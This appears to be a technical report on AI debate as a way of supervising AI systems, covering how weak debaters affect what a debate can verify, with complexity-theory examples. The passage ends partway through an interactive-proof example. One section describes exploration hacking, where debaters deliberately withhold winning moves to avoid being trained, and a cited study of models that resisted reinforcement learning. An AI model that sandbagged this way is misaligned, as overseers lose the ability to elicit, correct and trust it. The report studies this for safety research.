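# How limits on debaters' ability change what AI debate can verify

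## How a debate settles a statement

AI debate is a proposed way to supervise AI systems whose work people cannot check directly. Two AI systems argue over an answer, a weaker judge decides which of them won, and the developers use that verdict to train both. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018), a paper from OpenAI, proposed the method and showed that, in theory, a judge of modest ability can correctly decide questions far harder than the judge could answer alone. The proof assumes that both debaters play perfectly. Real systems do not, and it is far from obvious how much of the guarantee still holds when one or both debaters fall short.

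*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes how a debate might go when an AI coder submits a code change (a "pull request") too large for the person who should approve it to read in full. A second AI system reviews the code and claims that a certain function returns a wrong value on a certain input. The coder traces the function through that input to show that the value is right. The reviewer picks out one step of the trace, a call to a library function, and claims that the library does not behave that way. The coder cites the library's documentation, and the reviewer replies that the production environment runs a different version from the one documented. The judge can quickly check which version is running without understanding the rest of the change.

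If the reviewer is weak, he may attack the wrong function in a change that contains a bug. The coder answers him correctly and the judge approves the faulty code, which in training rewards bugs. If the coder is weak, she may be unable to produce the trace or document that would answer the reviewer, even though her change is good. The judge then rejects it, which in training punishes sound work.

### The game and its two guarantees

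In the game proposed by Irving and colleagues, two debaters see a question and state their answers, which may be the same. They then take turns making brief statements up to a limit. A judge reads the exchange and picks a winner, following an instruction such as to choose whoever said the most useful true thing. The game is zero-sum. After training, developers can use the answer without running the debate. The approach relies on the hypothesis that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", and Irving and colleagues say that whether this holds in a given setting is an empirical question.

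The *first debater*, Alice, moves first and defends an answer. The *second debater*, Bob, attacks it. The *judge*, a limited human or program, decides from the transcript. Alice is also called the prover, Bob the critic or estimator, and the judge the verifier.

Debate rules are trustworthy if they have two properties, *completeness* and *soundness*. Completeness means that an honest Alice wins when her claim is true, whatever Bob does, and soundness means that an honest Bob wins when her claim is false, whatever Alice does. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) quantifies these properties for judges who may err at random. The judge must side with Alice with probability at least c when the statement is true and at most s when it is false, where c > 1/2 > s. If there is a constant gap between c and s, repeating the debate and taking the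 majority verdict can make the probability of error arbitrarily small. A protocol *settles* a statement if the verdict is right with high probability when the honest side plays its best available strategy.

Completeness therefore depends only on Alice's ability, and it failed in the example with the weak coder. Soundness depends only on Bob's ability, and it failed in the example with the weak reviewer.

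Papers differ on who argues for what, which can mislead readers. In some, the question has a yes-or-no answer, and Alice always argues "yes" while Bob always argues "no". Irving and colleagues use this convention to prove their theorem, and the 2023 paper on doubly-efficient debate uses it too. In others, Alice picks the answer and then has to defend it. Prover-estimator debate works this way, as does the protocol in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026). Practical training runs do too. For example, in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), a study of reinforcement learning from AI feedback, Alice offers a solution to a problem, Bob criticises it, Alice rebuts and a judge decides.

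With fixed sides, Alice has to defend a falsehood whenever the true answer is "no", so her weakness can only make the debate fail on statements whose answer is "yes". If she picks the answer, she also has to be able to defend a correct "no", so her weakness can make the debate fail on both kinds of statement. Results stated in terms of complexity classes, including those on limiting only one debater, are easiest to understand with fixed sides, so this report reads them that way. Prover-estimator debate and the protocol of Li and colleagues keep the answer-first convention.

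### Questions with witnesses, counterexamples and winning strategies

Describing which statements a debate can settle requires a measure of their difficulty. Complexity theory provides one by sorting yes-or-no problems into classes by the resources needed to solve or check them. A problem is usually considered feasible if it can be solved in *polynomial time*, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length n, such as n² or n³, rather than exponentially, as 2ⁿ does.

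Code again supplies the examples, provided that the code itself runs quickly.

Anyone can check whether a function returns 7 on a given input by running it. The class **P** consists of the problems that a polynomial-time procedure can solve, so a polynomial-time judge needs no debaters for them.

Suppose we want to know whether any 200-bit input makes a function crash. There are 2²⁰⁰ such inputs, too many to try, but a person who is given one that causes a crash can confirm it by running the function. A short piece of evidence like this is called a *witness*. **NP** is the class of problems whose "yes" answers have witnesses that a polynomial-time procedure can check.

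A single failing input refutes the claim that a function works on every input, but if the claim is true, it may have no short proof. Statements of this kind, that no counterexample exists, make up the class **coNP**.

A circuit can be rebuilt with at most a hundred logic gates if *there is* a circuit of that size that gives the same output as the original *for every* input. Showing the judge a small circuit does not settle whether this is true, because the judge still has to rule out an input on which the two circuits disagree. Each further switch between "there is" and "for every" moves a problem one level up the **polynomial hierarchy**. NP is the first level, the small-circuit question belongs to the second, and the class at level n for statements that begin with "there is" is called ΣₙP.

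**PSPACE** is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. One example is deciding whether the first player has a winning strategy from a given position in a game like Go with a limit on turns. A winning strategy means that there is a move such that for every reply there is another move, and so on to the end of the game. The number of switches between "there is" and "for every" grows with the size of the board. PSPACE contains every class above it in this list. Most researchers believe that the classes differ, but nobody has proved it, so any claim that limiting a debater moves a debate down from one class to another depends on that belief.

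### Acting out a formula

Irving and colleagues replace the human judge with a polynomial-time algorithm H, which takes the question q and the transcript and outputs "yes" or "no". If Alice makes a single statement x, a perfect Alice wins exactly when some x convinces H:

∃x H(q, x)

If only Alice makes a move, she needs an x that the judge H accepts for the question q. This is written ∃x H(q, x), where ∃ means "there is", and a debate of this kind settles NP. If Bob may reply with y, Alice needs an x that survives every reply. The formula becomes ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y), where ∀ means "for every", and the debate settles the second level of the polynomial hierarchy. Each further turn adds a quantifier, ∃ for Alice and ∀ for Bob. A debate of n moves therefore settles ΣₙP, and a debate whose number of moves may grow polynomially with the length of the question settles all of PSPACE.

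Perfect play gives the right verdict because the debater who is right always has a winning strategy. If the formula is true, Alice has a move that keeps it true, and she has another after any reply from Bob, until H says "yes". If the formula is false, Bob has a reply to any move by Alice that keeps it false.

A three-move game shows how this works. Alice names a number from 1 to 3, Bob names one, Alice names another, and Alice wins if the three add up to 7. The statement in dispute is that Alice can always win, meaning there is an x such that for every y there is a z with x + y + z = 7. It is true because she can open with 3 and then answer Bob's 1, 2 or 3 with 3, 2 or 1. Any other opening lets Bob win. If she opens with 2, for instance, he can say 1, and she would need a 4. The judge only has to add up the three numbers, without analysing the possible moves.

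Raising the target to 8 makes the statement false. Alice can still open with 3 and hope Bob makes a mistake. Bob beats her by saying 1, since she would again need a 4, but if he says 2 or 3, she can reach 8. A perfect Bob says 1. A Bob who picks at random fails to do so two times in three, and then a judge who adds correctly accepts a false statement. An Alice who opens at random has the same trouble in the true version, where two of her three openings give up a win she could have forced.

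If the debate had a hundred moves instead of three, there would be 3¹⁰⁰ possible transcripts, about 5 × 10⁴⁷, but the judge would still add up only one list of a hundred numbers. Debate is powerful because it lets the judge settle a question whose answer depends on the whole tree of possible arguments by reading one path through it. That path is evidence about the tree only if both players chose their moves well.

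A debate in ordinary language has the same structure but is less tidy. Irving and colleagues imagine Alice recommending Alaska for a holiday. Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time, and Bob answers that the expedited service takes only two weeks. If Alice had switched to Hawaii partway through, she would have lost, because Bali was already a sufficient answer to Alaska. The debate ends when a debater believes no further statement can change the judge's mind and resigns. It does not end as soon as the judge feels sure, because the judge might have felt sure after Bali and again after the passport. A debater who overlooks the expedited service would resign a move too soon, so the debaters' skill also affects when the debate ends.

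To prove the full theorem, Irving and colleagues need only the textbook fact that every problem in PSPACE can be written as an alternating formula with polynomially many turns and a polynomial-time check at the end. The mathematics predates AI debate, and Li and colleagues trace the idea to work by Chandra and others in 1981 on alternating Turing machines, whose steps switch between "there is" and "for every". Sudan (2003), in *Advanced Complexity Theory*, taught it at MIT using the example of election candidates and a polynomial-time audience. The audience can decide problems in P with no input from the candidates, problems in NP with a fixed input, and problems in PSPACE with a full debate. Irving and colleagues added the proposal to train AI systems on such a game.

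A debate can settle a claim even when the computation behind it is far too long to write down. In one example, Alice claims to know exactly how many primes there are below 2ⁿ. She states the total and the count for the lower half of the range, which fixes the count for the upper half by subtraction. If the total is wrong, the count for at least one half is wrong too, and Bob says which. Alice splits that half again, Bob chooses again, and after about n rounds they disagree about a single number. The judge then tests whether that number is prime, which takes time polynomial in n. For n = 200, this means about 200 rounds, a little arithmetic and one primality test, instead of counting primes among 2²⁰⁰ numbers.

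Bob's task is harder because he has to know the true count to point at the false half. The best algorithm the paper cites for finding that count takes roughly 2^(n/2) steps, or about 10³⁰ when n is 200. The paper uses the complexity classes as an analogy to argue that the judge need not be the bottleneck, with no expectation that machine learning will reach all of PSPACE.

### How little the judge has to read

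A polynomially long transcript can still be far too long for a person to read. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) therefore measures how much the judge has to read. The *debate query complexity* of a problem is the smallest number of bits, counted across the question and the transcript, that a judge can inspect while still letting the honest debater always force the right verdict. The paper proves that PSPACE/poly is exactly the class of problems for which this number grows only like log n, where n is the length of the question. PSPACE/poly extends PSPACE by giving the solver an advice string of polynomial length, which is the same for all questions of a given length.

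The proof uses a technique called cross-examination. A polynomial-time judge amounts to a circuit of m logic gates, with m polynomial in n. The debaters first hold their ordinary debate. Alice, who argues "no" in this paper, then writes out the value that every gate in the judge's circuit would have if the judge read the whole transcript. Bob points to a gate whose value does not follow from its two inputs, or to the final gate if Alice gave its value as "yes". The judge reads Bob's pointer, which takes log₂ m bits, and then three more bits for the value of that gate and the values of its two inputs. If the gate is wrong, or the final gate reads "yes", Bob wins. Otherwise Alice does. The judge reads log₂ m + 3 bits in total, and letting the other side start changes this count by at most one.

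Brown-Cohen and colleagues summarize this as around 20 queries for a question of a million bits. That figure is best read as a minimum, because a judge who makes k queries can depend on at most about 2ᵏ different bits. If all n bits of a question matter, the judge needs at least log₂ n queries, which is about 20 for a million bits. The number of queries that cross-examination guarantees will be enough depends on the size of the judge's circuit. For a circuit of n² gates it is about 43, which is still tiny compared with the length of the transcript.

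An earlier theorem requires even less reading, though it counts reading differently. *Probabilistically Checkable Debate Systems and Nonapproximability of PSPACE-Hard Functions* (Condon, Feigenbaum and colleagues, 1995) shows that a judge who tosses about log n coins to choose where to look, and then reads a constant number of bits of the debate, can settle exactly the problems in PSPACE. However, this count leaves out reading the question, and the judge has a fixed chance of error on false statements. The 2026 paper counts reading the question too, and under that count choosing at random saves almost no queries, since a randomised judge still needs at least log₂ n − 3 when every bit of the question matters.

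Cross-examination reduces only the judge's work. Alice has to write more, and Bob has one more error to find, although he can find it by checking her gates one by one. The rest of the debate is as hard for them as it was before. Brown-Cohen and colleagues define both debaters as all-powerful and list debaters with limited computation among their open problems.

### Perfect play

For the verdict on a statement to be correct, only one debater has to play perfectly, Alice if the statement is true and Bob if it is false. The people running the debate do not know which debater that is, so the guarantee has to assume that both debaters find a winning move whenever one exists.

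Li and colleagues point out that the PSPACE result requires Bob to work out for himself which of Alice's subclaims is flawed, and that this may be much harder than writing the subclaims was. Bob could do it if both debaters could solve every problem in PSPACE, but debaters in an actual training run can't. The paper on prover-estimator debate calls the assumption of unlimited computation too strong, and its protocol is designed to address false arguments in which neither debater can find the flaw. Training also isn't guaranteed to produce debaters that play as well as their limits allow. OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018), the announcement that accompanied the original proposal, noted that self-play had worked well for Go and other games, but that there was no theoretical guarantee that debaters trained the same way would arrive at optimal play or at correct statements.

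## Ways to model a debater that is not good enough

A debater can fall short of perfect play by running out of time, making occasional mistakes, considering too few moves, or deliberately withholding a winning argument. A theorem's choice of model matters because a weakness that hurts Alice more than Bob under one model can hurt both equally under another. Comparing the models requires a single test that applies to all of them.

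### The settled set

A protocol consists of the rules of the debate and the judge. With the protocol fixed, Alice chooses her strategy from a set 𝒜, and Bob chooses his from a set ℬ. An ideal debater's set contains every possible strategy, while a capped debater's set is missing some. A true statement is settled if some strategy A in 𝒜 wins with high probability against every opponent the model allows. A false statement is settled if some strategy B in ℬ wins with high probability against every dishonest Alice the model allows. The *settled set* contains all the settled statements.

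If the cap is a time limit, this definition has a loophole. Suppose the statement is that some 200-bit input crashes a function. Finding the input may take far longer than Alice is allowed, but one of the fast programs in 𝒜 just prints the right 200 bits. That program defends the statement, even though nobody knows which program it is. Closing the loophole requires a definition that covers a whole family of statements, with one A that defends all the true ones and one B that refutes all the false ones. Brown-Cohen and colleagues define success this way in doubly-efficient debate, where two honest debaters and a judge are fixed in advance and the same three have to work on every input.

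### Capped and unlimited opponents

The same definition limits the running time of the honest debaters but lets a dishonest opponent compute for as long as necessary. This cap can only shrink the settled set, because it leaves Alice fewer ways to defend a true statement and Bob fewer ways to refute a false one, while the dishonest opponent keeps every strategy.

A cap on the dishonest debater's ability can enlarge the settled set. In the three-number game with target 7, an Alice who opens at random loses to a perfect Bob two times in three. But if Bob can only say 3, this weak Alice can defend a true statement whatever her opening, because she can follow 1 + 3 with 3, 2 + 3 with 2, and 3 + 3 with 1.

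When the target is 8, Bob is the one who needs to play well, and the same cap makes him lose. Alice opens with 3, Bob says 3, and she says 2 to reach 8.

Cryptographers make a similar choice for systems in which a single prover, with no opponent, tries to convince a judge. *On Doubly-Efficient Interactive Proof Systems* defines systems in which the honest prover must run in polynomial time, but the judge must withstand every cheating strategy, feasible or not. An *argument system* only has to withstand cheaters with limited computation. Under a standard assumption about hash functions, this weaker requirement lets the judge check an NP statement in time that grows with the logarithm of the time needed to check its witness directly. Savings that large are unlikely to be possible against cheaters with unlimited computation. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) gives systems of both kinds for computations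 that call on an outside source of judgments and can tolerate some wrong answers from it.

If the same cap on ability applies to both debaters, the honest one has fewer ways to win and the dishonest one has fewer ways to stop it, so the set of questions that debate can settle could grow or shrink. Brown-Cohen and colleagues observe that the earlier theory, which gave both debaters unlimited computation, left open whether limits would favour the dishonest debater.

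When the opponent's ability is capped, it also matters whether Bob must have one strategy that beats every Alice or may have a different strategy for each. *Repeated Games with Finite Automata* (Ben-Porath, 1991) provides an example from game theory, in which players have to use machines with a limited number of internal states. A machine's current state determines its move, and that state together with the opponent's move determines the next state.

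Suppose two such machines play odds and evens, in which each shows one or two fingers per round and one machine wins if the total is odd, the other if it is even. Any n-state machine can be beaten in every round by another n-state machine that runs in step with it and always plays the winning move. It is much harder for a single machine to beat every n-state machine. Ben-Porath proved that a machine with polynomially more states gains no advantage in the limit as n grows. The smaller machine can repeat a random sequence of n moves, and the larger one has too few states to predict most such sequences. A machine with exponentially more states can first identify its opponent and then exploit it.

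Guarantees for debate differ in the same way. Li and colleagues give Bob one honest strategy that wins against any dishonest Alice with overwhelming probability. They point out that prover-estimator debate guarantees only that each dishonest Alice has some Bob who beats her, and this Bob may depend on her strategy in a complicated way. They expect training to reach their kind of equilibrium more reliably. The settled set defined above uses the stronger requirement, that the same Bob works against every Alice.

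### Fixed and redesigned protocols

A debater who is too weak for one set of rules may be strong enough for another. In the extreme case, Bob picks his moves at random. He almost never wins a long debate in which he has to find one particular reply at every turn.

However, Condon, Feigenbaum and colleagues proved in *Random Debaters and the Hardness of Approximating Stochastic Functions* that debate with a random Bob can settle every problem in PSPACE, if Alice is ideal and the protocol is designed for such a Bob. The judge tosses about as few coins and reads about as little of the debate as in their earlier theorem for two ideal debaters. An ideal Alice always wins if the statement is true, and if it is false, she wins with probability at most 1/3 whatever she does.

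The proof builds on earlier work that turns logical statements into claims about polynomials. Two different polynomials of degree d agree at no more than d points. If Alice gives a false polynomial of degree 10 and Bob picks one of a million points at random, he has at most one chance in 100,000 of picking a point where it agrees with the true one. Bob can therefore find a lie by choosing points at random, whereas in the original debate he might have had to find the single branch that contained it.

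Modeling a weak debater as a random challenger requires a precise description of what the judge is computing. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that the main theorems about interactive proofs, including the one showing that a random challenger is enough to verify any problem in PSPACE, fail once the computation can consult a black box. Since they model human judgment as a black box, the result for random challengers does not carry over to questions that depend on human judgment.

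Random play is also an odd way to model weakness, because Alice cannot predict what a random Bob will attack. A Bob who always attacks the first subclaim is weaker, since Alice can put her error in the second.

Li and colleagues redesign the rules differently, letting Bob win by objecting that Alice's argument is too fragile. Suppose a claim is true if most of 99 published papers are correct and support it, and Alice says that exactly 50 do. One bad paper among the 50 would overturn her conclusion, so under ordinary rules Bob may have to check them all. Under the new rules, he can object that her argument is fragile instead. This makes his job easier, but Alice can now lose when her claim is true if she has no sturdier argument for it.

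A theorem about a limited debater therefore has to specify whether the rules are fixed. A weak Bob who fails under one protocol might succeed under another, so showing that he can't succeed at all requires an argument that covers every protocol.

### Limits on computation

Theorists most often model a weak debater by limiting its resources. A time limit restricts the number of steps the debater may take. A circuit-size limit restricts the number of logic gates in its strategy, which is a natural way to describe a trained neural network of fixed size. A query limit restricts only how many times the debater may consult a source such as human judgment. These limits describe a debater that cannot finish a computation the argument depends on. They work less well for one that lacks a document or a skill, because more time may not supply either. Theorists model limits on knowledge separately.

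Resource limits also don't account for how hard it is to find a strategy. Ben-Porath distinguishes the complexity of a strategy from the complexity of choosing it, and assumes that a player can consider every strategy up to the permitted size. A short program for refuting false claims might exist, and so belong to ℬ, even though training would never find it.

The alignment team at UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, has sketched a safety case for debate, which is a structured argument that a system trained through debate is safe enough to use. A developer would have to show that a pair of efficient debaters in equilibrium exists and, separately, that training can find such a pair in a realistic time. The team suggests a proof for the first claim but has only weak evidence, from simpler games, for the second. It also warns that debaters may know something through heuristics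 learned from many examples but struggle to turn it into a deductive argument.

A model can allow long computations but reduce a debater's payoff for using them. *Algorithmic Rationality* (Halpern and Pass, 2014) describes a game in which you are shown a large odd number and asked whether it is prime. You win $2 for a correct answer and lose $1,000 for a wrong one, but you can decline to answer and take $1. Ordinary game theory ignores the effort of computing, so you should always work out the answer. If that effort lowers your payoff by more than $1, you do better to decline. Similarly, Bob may be able to find the bug in a piece of code but stop looking because the search would lower his payoff by more than winning would add.

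This model describes debaters whose effort depends on the stakes, which a fixed cap cannot do, but it has two drawbacks for debate. First, Halpern and Pass assume that the players know which program is best without having to work it out, so the work of finding a strategy is missing here too. Second, their games may have no equilibrium. Their example is a version of rock-paper-scissors in which playing at random lowers a player's score by one point more than playing a fixed move does. A player who randomizes can always gain by switching to the best fixed move, which does at least as well against the opponent and avoids the extra one-point penalty. But if both play fixed moves, at least one can gain by switching to a move that beats the other's. The game therefore has no equilibrium, so a guarantee about equilibrium play does not apply to it.

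A debater's limit can also be set relative to the other debater. In its safety case sketch, UK AISI asks that Bob need only polynomially more computation than Alice, a condition chosen with prover-estimator debate in mind. Relative limits suit training in which both debaters are versions of one model, because developers can control how much computation each gets more easily than they can work out how much a question needs. But "polynomially more" covers a wide range: for a question of length n = 1,000, a factor of n is a thousand and a factor of n³ is a billion.

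An advantage of a given size also matters more in some games than in others. In Ben-Porath's repeated game, a machine with polynomially more states than its opponent gains nothing from them in the limit, because it can use them only to predict its opponent. A debater may instead need extra computation to check a fact, and then even a small shortfall can decide the debate.

### An error rate for each move

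Real debaters also make mistakes on questions well within their abilities. Handfield, Garcia and colleagues (2025), in *Cooperative Dilemmas in Rational Debate*, model this with α, the probability that an invalid argument is accepted. Their two debaters hold beliefs about several propositions, and each argument rules out some combinations of true and false. When α is zero, no argument rules out the truth, and the most combative pair of strategies in their comparison gives the most accurate beliefs at every expected length of debate. When α is above zero, an invalid argument can rule out the truth, and later arguments can lead the debaters further from it. Less argumentative strategies then do better in long debates.

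That model has no judge, and its debaters want to reach the truth themselves, so we can't treat its results as predictions about AI debate. It still shows why a small error rate matters more as a debate grows longer. How much the error rate matters to each debater depends on what counts as one error.

In this report's own example, Alice splits a claim into three subclaims and says whether each is true. Bob picks an answer he says is wrong, and Alice splits that subclaim into three more. After four levels, the judge checks the last subclaim without error. If each debater makes the right move at each level with probability 0.95, an honest Alice gets through all four levels with probability 0.95⁴, or about 0.81, and an honest Bob has the same chance.

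Now suppose that Alice gets each subanswer right with probability 0.95. She gives three at each of four levels, and a perfect opponent will attack any mistake, so she needs all 12 to be right, which has probability 0.95¹², or about 0.54. Bob makes only one choice per level. If he still picks a flawed subclaim with probability 0.95, his chance of doing so at all four levels remains about 0.81. With ten subclaims per level, Alice would need 40 right answers, and her chance would fall to about 0.13. Bob's would not change.

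This may overestimate Bob, who has to judge all three subclaims to find the flawed one. Suppose exactly one is flawed and he judges each correctly with probability 0.95. He then picks at random among those he thinks are wrong, or among all three if he thinks none is. He finds the flaw about 92% of the time at each level, and at all four levels with probability 0.71. Alice is still worse off, but the gap is smaller.

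| What has an error rate of 5% | Honest Alice survives | Honest Bob survives |
|---|---|---|
| Each debater's whole move | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Each of Alice's subanswers; Bob's choice as a whole | 0.54 | 0.81 |
| Each of Alice's subanswers; each of Bob's judgments | 0.54 | 0.71 |

All these figures assume that errors are independent, that a single error loses the debate, and that the opponent exploits every error. If Alice's errors came in clusters, so that at each level she got all three subanswers right with probability 0.95, her chance would be back at 0.81. Errors also probably depend on what the opponent does. A dishonest Alice will put her false subclaim where Bob is likely to miss it, so a Bob who errs on 5% of ordinary subclaims may err far more often on hers.

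Repeating the debate and taking the majority verdict helps only a debater whose chance of winning a single debate is above one half. If the repetitions are independent, 101 debates raise Alice's chance from 0.54 to about 0.79, and more debates raise it further. If her chance starts at 0.13, repetition makes the wrong verdict almost certain. If she makes the same mistake every time, repetition changes nothing.

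Some theorems require Alice to be accurate as well as to have enough computing power. In Brown-Cohen and colleagues' prover-estimator debate, Bob assigns probabilities to Alice's subclaims, and Alice chooses which to debate further. UK AISI's research agenda *Computational Complexity Theory* notes that the proof of completeness requires her to estimate probabilities accurately enough to choose well, and lists weakening this requirement as an open problem.

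### Search budgets and ratings

Developers can vary a language model's strength without retraining it by changing how many candidate moves it generates. In *best-of-N* sampling, the model generates N moves and a scoring procedure picks one. If each sample independently has probability p of being a winning move, the probability that at least one wins is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ.

Giving both debaters the same N does not make them equally able. Suppose N is 16, one in five of Alice's samples is a good defence, and one in fifty of Bob's is a good attack. Alice then has at least one good move with probability 0.97, and Bob has one with probability 0.28. The formula also requires a scoring procedure that can recognise a good move. If finding the flaw takes a computation that the model cannot carry out, then p, the probability that a sample is good, is close to zero and no realistic N will help.

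A skill rating such as Elo, which comes from chess, measures a debater's ability by wins and losses instead of resources. The difference between two debaters' ratings predicts who will win. On the usual scale, a debater rated 200 points higher than an opponent should score about 76%. Ratings are convenient for experiments because they put models of different designs on a single scale.

Ratings, however, are a poor fit for the settled set. A rating does not specify which strategies a debater can use, and it averages over questions, so two debaters with the same rating may fail on different statements. It also depends on the judge. A debater who can persuade the judge of either side of a question will earn a high rating, even though that skill does not help the truth win. To measure the skill that debate requires, a rating would have to separate wins on the correct side from wins on the wrong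 one.

### Debaters who hold back

A debater may be able to find the winning move and still not play it. Deliberately underperforming in this way during training is called *exploration hacking*. Reinforcement learning strengthens a move when the model tries it and earns a reward, so a model can keep a move from being strengthened by never trying it. In UK AISI's example, debaters avoid certain good counterarguments because they do not want humans to know about them.

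In *Exploration Hacking*, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned language models to underperform on selected tasks. The models then resisted reinforcement learning meant to bring out their abilities, while performing normally on related tasks. They also found that current frontier models can reason explicitly about suppressing their exploration when they have enough information about their training. These results show that the behaviour is possible, but the resistant models were trained to behave that way, so the results give little idea of how often a debater would do so unprompted.

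For a single verdict, it makes no difference whether Bob cannot find the bug or will not mention it. In the definition of the settled set, ℬ should therefore contain the strategies he will play, which may be fewer than he could play. The difference matters when developers try to fix the problem, because more computation can help a debater who is short of time but not one who is holding back. A debater who chooses which moves to withhold is also unlikely to leave out a random sample of them, which is what the error-rate model assumes. If one model plays both sides, Alice and Bob may withhold the same argument, and neither will expose the other's omission.

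UK AISI proposes several ways to look for exploration hacking. One is to keep Alice fixed and continue training Bob against her. If her reward falls only a little, that is some evidence she was already playing as well as she could. Another is to apply best-of-N sampling to a model that developers mostly trust, and use the results to estimate the least that further training should achieve. UK AISI says it does not yet know how to obtain robust guarantees and expects to need new techniques that examine a model's internal workings. In its research agenda, it also asks for a change to the debate itself, such as letting debaters propose extensions to answers that are correct but could be better.

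## Capping one debater and leaving the other ideal

If only Bob is capped, the judge may accept a false statement because Bob fails to refute it, and if only Alice is capped, the judge may reject a true statement because Alice fails to defend it. A short argument converts each case into the other, so any theorem about a weak Bob gives a corresponding theorem about a weak Alice.

### Swapping the sides

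Suppose Alice argues "yes", that some input crashes a function, and Bob argues "no", that none does. If the statement is changed to "no input crashes the function", the debater who argued "no" now argues "yes", so the two swap names. They make the same arguments as before, and the judge reverses the verdict. A limit on Bob in the first debate is therefore a limit on Alice in the second.

The only complication is that Bob moves first after the swap, whereas by convention Alice does. Giving Alice an empty opening move restores the usual order and adds one move. This *mirror argument* shows that if a protocol settles a set of statements with a capped Bob and an ideal Alice, a protocol at most one move longer settles their negations with a capped Alice and an ideal Bob.

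Gezer (2026), in *Constant-Coin Complete-Information Debates for P with Arbitrarily Small Strong Error*, defines strategies with the same symmetry. On the tree of possible moves, a strategy for Alice keeps one branch wherever she moves and every branch wherever Bob moves, and a strategy for Bob does the reverse.

When an ideal Alice faces the random Bob of Condon and colleagues, the judge can err only on false statements. Making Alice random and Bob ideal limits the judge's errors to true statements instead. The argument also requires fixed sides, with Alice always arguing "yes".

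The implications of the mirror argument depend on whether a class of problems is *closed under complement*, meaning that it contains the negation of every problem in it. PSPACE is closed, because a program that answers a question within polynomial memory can answer the opposite question by reversing its output. So if a debate still settles all of PSPACE with a certain cap on Bob, it does so with the same cap on Alice instead.

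If a cap on Bob reduces the debate to NP, the same cap on Alice reduces it to coNP, which consists of the negations of NP statements. Most researchers believe that neither class contains the other, so it makes little sense to ask which loss is larger. They believe the same about each higher fixed level of the polynomial hierarchy and its complement class, though nobody has proved this for NP or any higher level.

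### Silent and predictable debaters

If Bob never speaks, Alice can combine all her statements into one, and a one-statement debate with a deterministic judge can decide exactly the problems in NP. If she falsely claims that a function works on every input, the judge never hears of an input where it fails, because only Bob could have named one.

The judge can verify some claims that no counterexample exists even if Bob is silent, because those claims have short proofs. Suppose Alice claims that a 600-digit number has no prime factor below a certain bound. She can prove it by listing all the number's prime factors. The judge then checks that their product is the number, that each is prime, and that none is below the bound.

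By the mirror argument, a debate between a silent Alice and an ideal Bob can settle statements in coNP. The judge accepts the statement unless Bob produces a counterexample. This works for "the function never crashes", but not for "some input crashes the function". If the second statement is true, Alice would need to name the input, but she is silent, and Bob has no reason to name it.

The claim developers want to check therefore determines which debater they can do without. They can check that a change has no bugs even if the coder stays silent, provided the judge can recognise a bug as soon as the reviewer points to it. In the pull request example the judge could not, because it took several more exchanges to decide whether the function returned a wrong value.

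If Bob always follows the same fast, deterministic program and the judge has a copy of it, he is no better than a silent Bob. Alice can work out in advance everything he will say, so she can send all her lines in a single message. The judge runs Bob's program to fill in his replies and then decides. Alice's message is again a witness that the judge can check quickly, so the debate settles the problems in NP.

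The result does not change if a dishonest Bob may depart from the program and use unlimited computation. If the statement is true, Alice has lines that beat every possible Bob, including the program. If it is false, the program beats every Alice. Playing her lines against the program therefore gives the right verdict in both cases.

A reviewer who always runs the same thousand tests is an example of this kind of Bob. If Alice knows the tests, she can write code with a bug that none of them catches. The judge could also have run the same tests without a reviewer.

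The judge may not have a copy of Bob, for instance if Bob is a trained network whose developers keep the weights secret. The weights can then serve as an advice string, and a debate with a deterministic Bob of polynomial size can still verify only problems in NP/poly, which is NP with such a string added. Most researchers believe that NP/poly does not contain all of coNP.

All this assumes that the judge has as much time as Bob. Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed doubly-efficient debate for a judge with much less time than the debaters. In that setting, even a predictable Bob can save the judge a lot of work.

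### A debater who tosses coins

A random Bob is no cleverer than a fixed program, yet a protocol designed for him can still settle all of PSPACE.

Playing well against chance can be as hard as playing well against a perfect opponent. In 1985, Papadimitriou introduced *games against nature*, in which one player chooses moves freely and the other, nature, moves at random. Condon and colleagues describe one in which a traveller tries to cross a network of one-way roads. Before each move, any road may fail, with a probability that depends on where the traveller is. Deciding whether some strategy gets the traveller across with probability at least 1/2 is PSPACE-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in PSPACE. Condon and colleagues also studied a solitaire version of Mah-Jongg with an unlimited number of tiles, some of them hidden and randomly ordered. They proved that even estimating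 the best chance of winning to within a certain factor is PSPACE-hard.

That doesn't yet make a random Bob useful to a judge. The traveller's best chance of success might be exactly 1/2 or very slightly less, and no practical number of trials would distinguish the two. The same problem arises in ordinary debates. Suppose Bob has 50 turns and must pick the one good reply out of three on each. A random Bob never wins if the statement is true, and wins with probability 3⁻⁵⁰ if it is false. Even when the statement is false, the judge would need to hold about 7 × 10²³ debates to expect a single win.

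An *interactive proof* gives the judge the constant gap that these games lack. An all-powerful prover tries to convince a polynomial-time judge who tosses coins. The judge accepts a true statement from an honest prover with probability above 2/3, and accepts a false one with probability below 1/3 whatever the prover does. If the prover sees each coin toss, this is the same as a debate between an ideal Alice and a random Bob. Hiding the tosses from the prover does not change which statements the prover can establish.

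IP is the class of problems with interactive proofs. Shamir proved in 1992 that IP = PSPACE, building on a method by Lund, Fortnow, Karloff and Nisan for counting the solutions of a formula.

A function takes two bits, x and y, and crashes only when both are 1. The polynomial p(x, y) = xy equals 1 at the crashing input and 0 at the other three, so its sum over all four inputs is the number of crashes, which is 1. Alice falsely claims that the function never crashes, which would make the sum 0.

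The judge asks Alice for a formula g(x) that gives the sum of p(x, 0) and p(x, 1) for any number x, including numbers other than 0 and 1. The true formula is g(x) = x. The judge will check that g(0) + g(1) equals the total Alice claimed, and the true formula fails this test because it gives 1. To protect her lie, Alice has to send a false formula, such as g(x) = 0. Bob then picks a random number, say 5. Alice's formula commits her to claiming that p(5, 0) + p(5, 1) = 0, when the true sum is 5.

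Alice has to repeat the trick for y. The true formula is now 5y, and she sends 0 again. Bob picks 3. Alice's formula gives p(5, 3) = 0, but the judge multiplies 5 by 3, gets 15, and rejects her claim.

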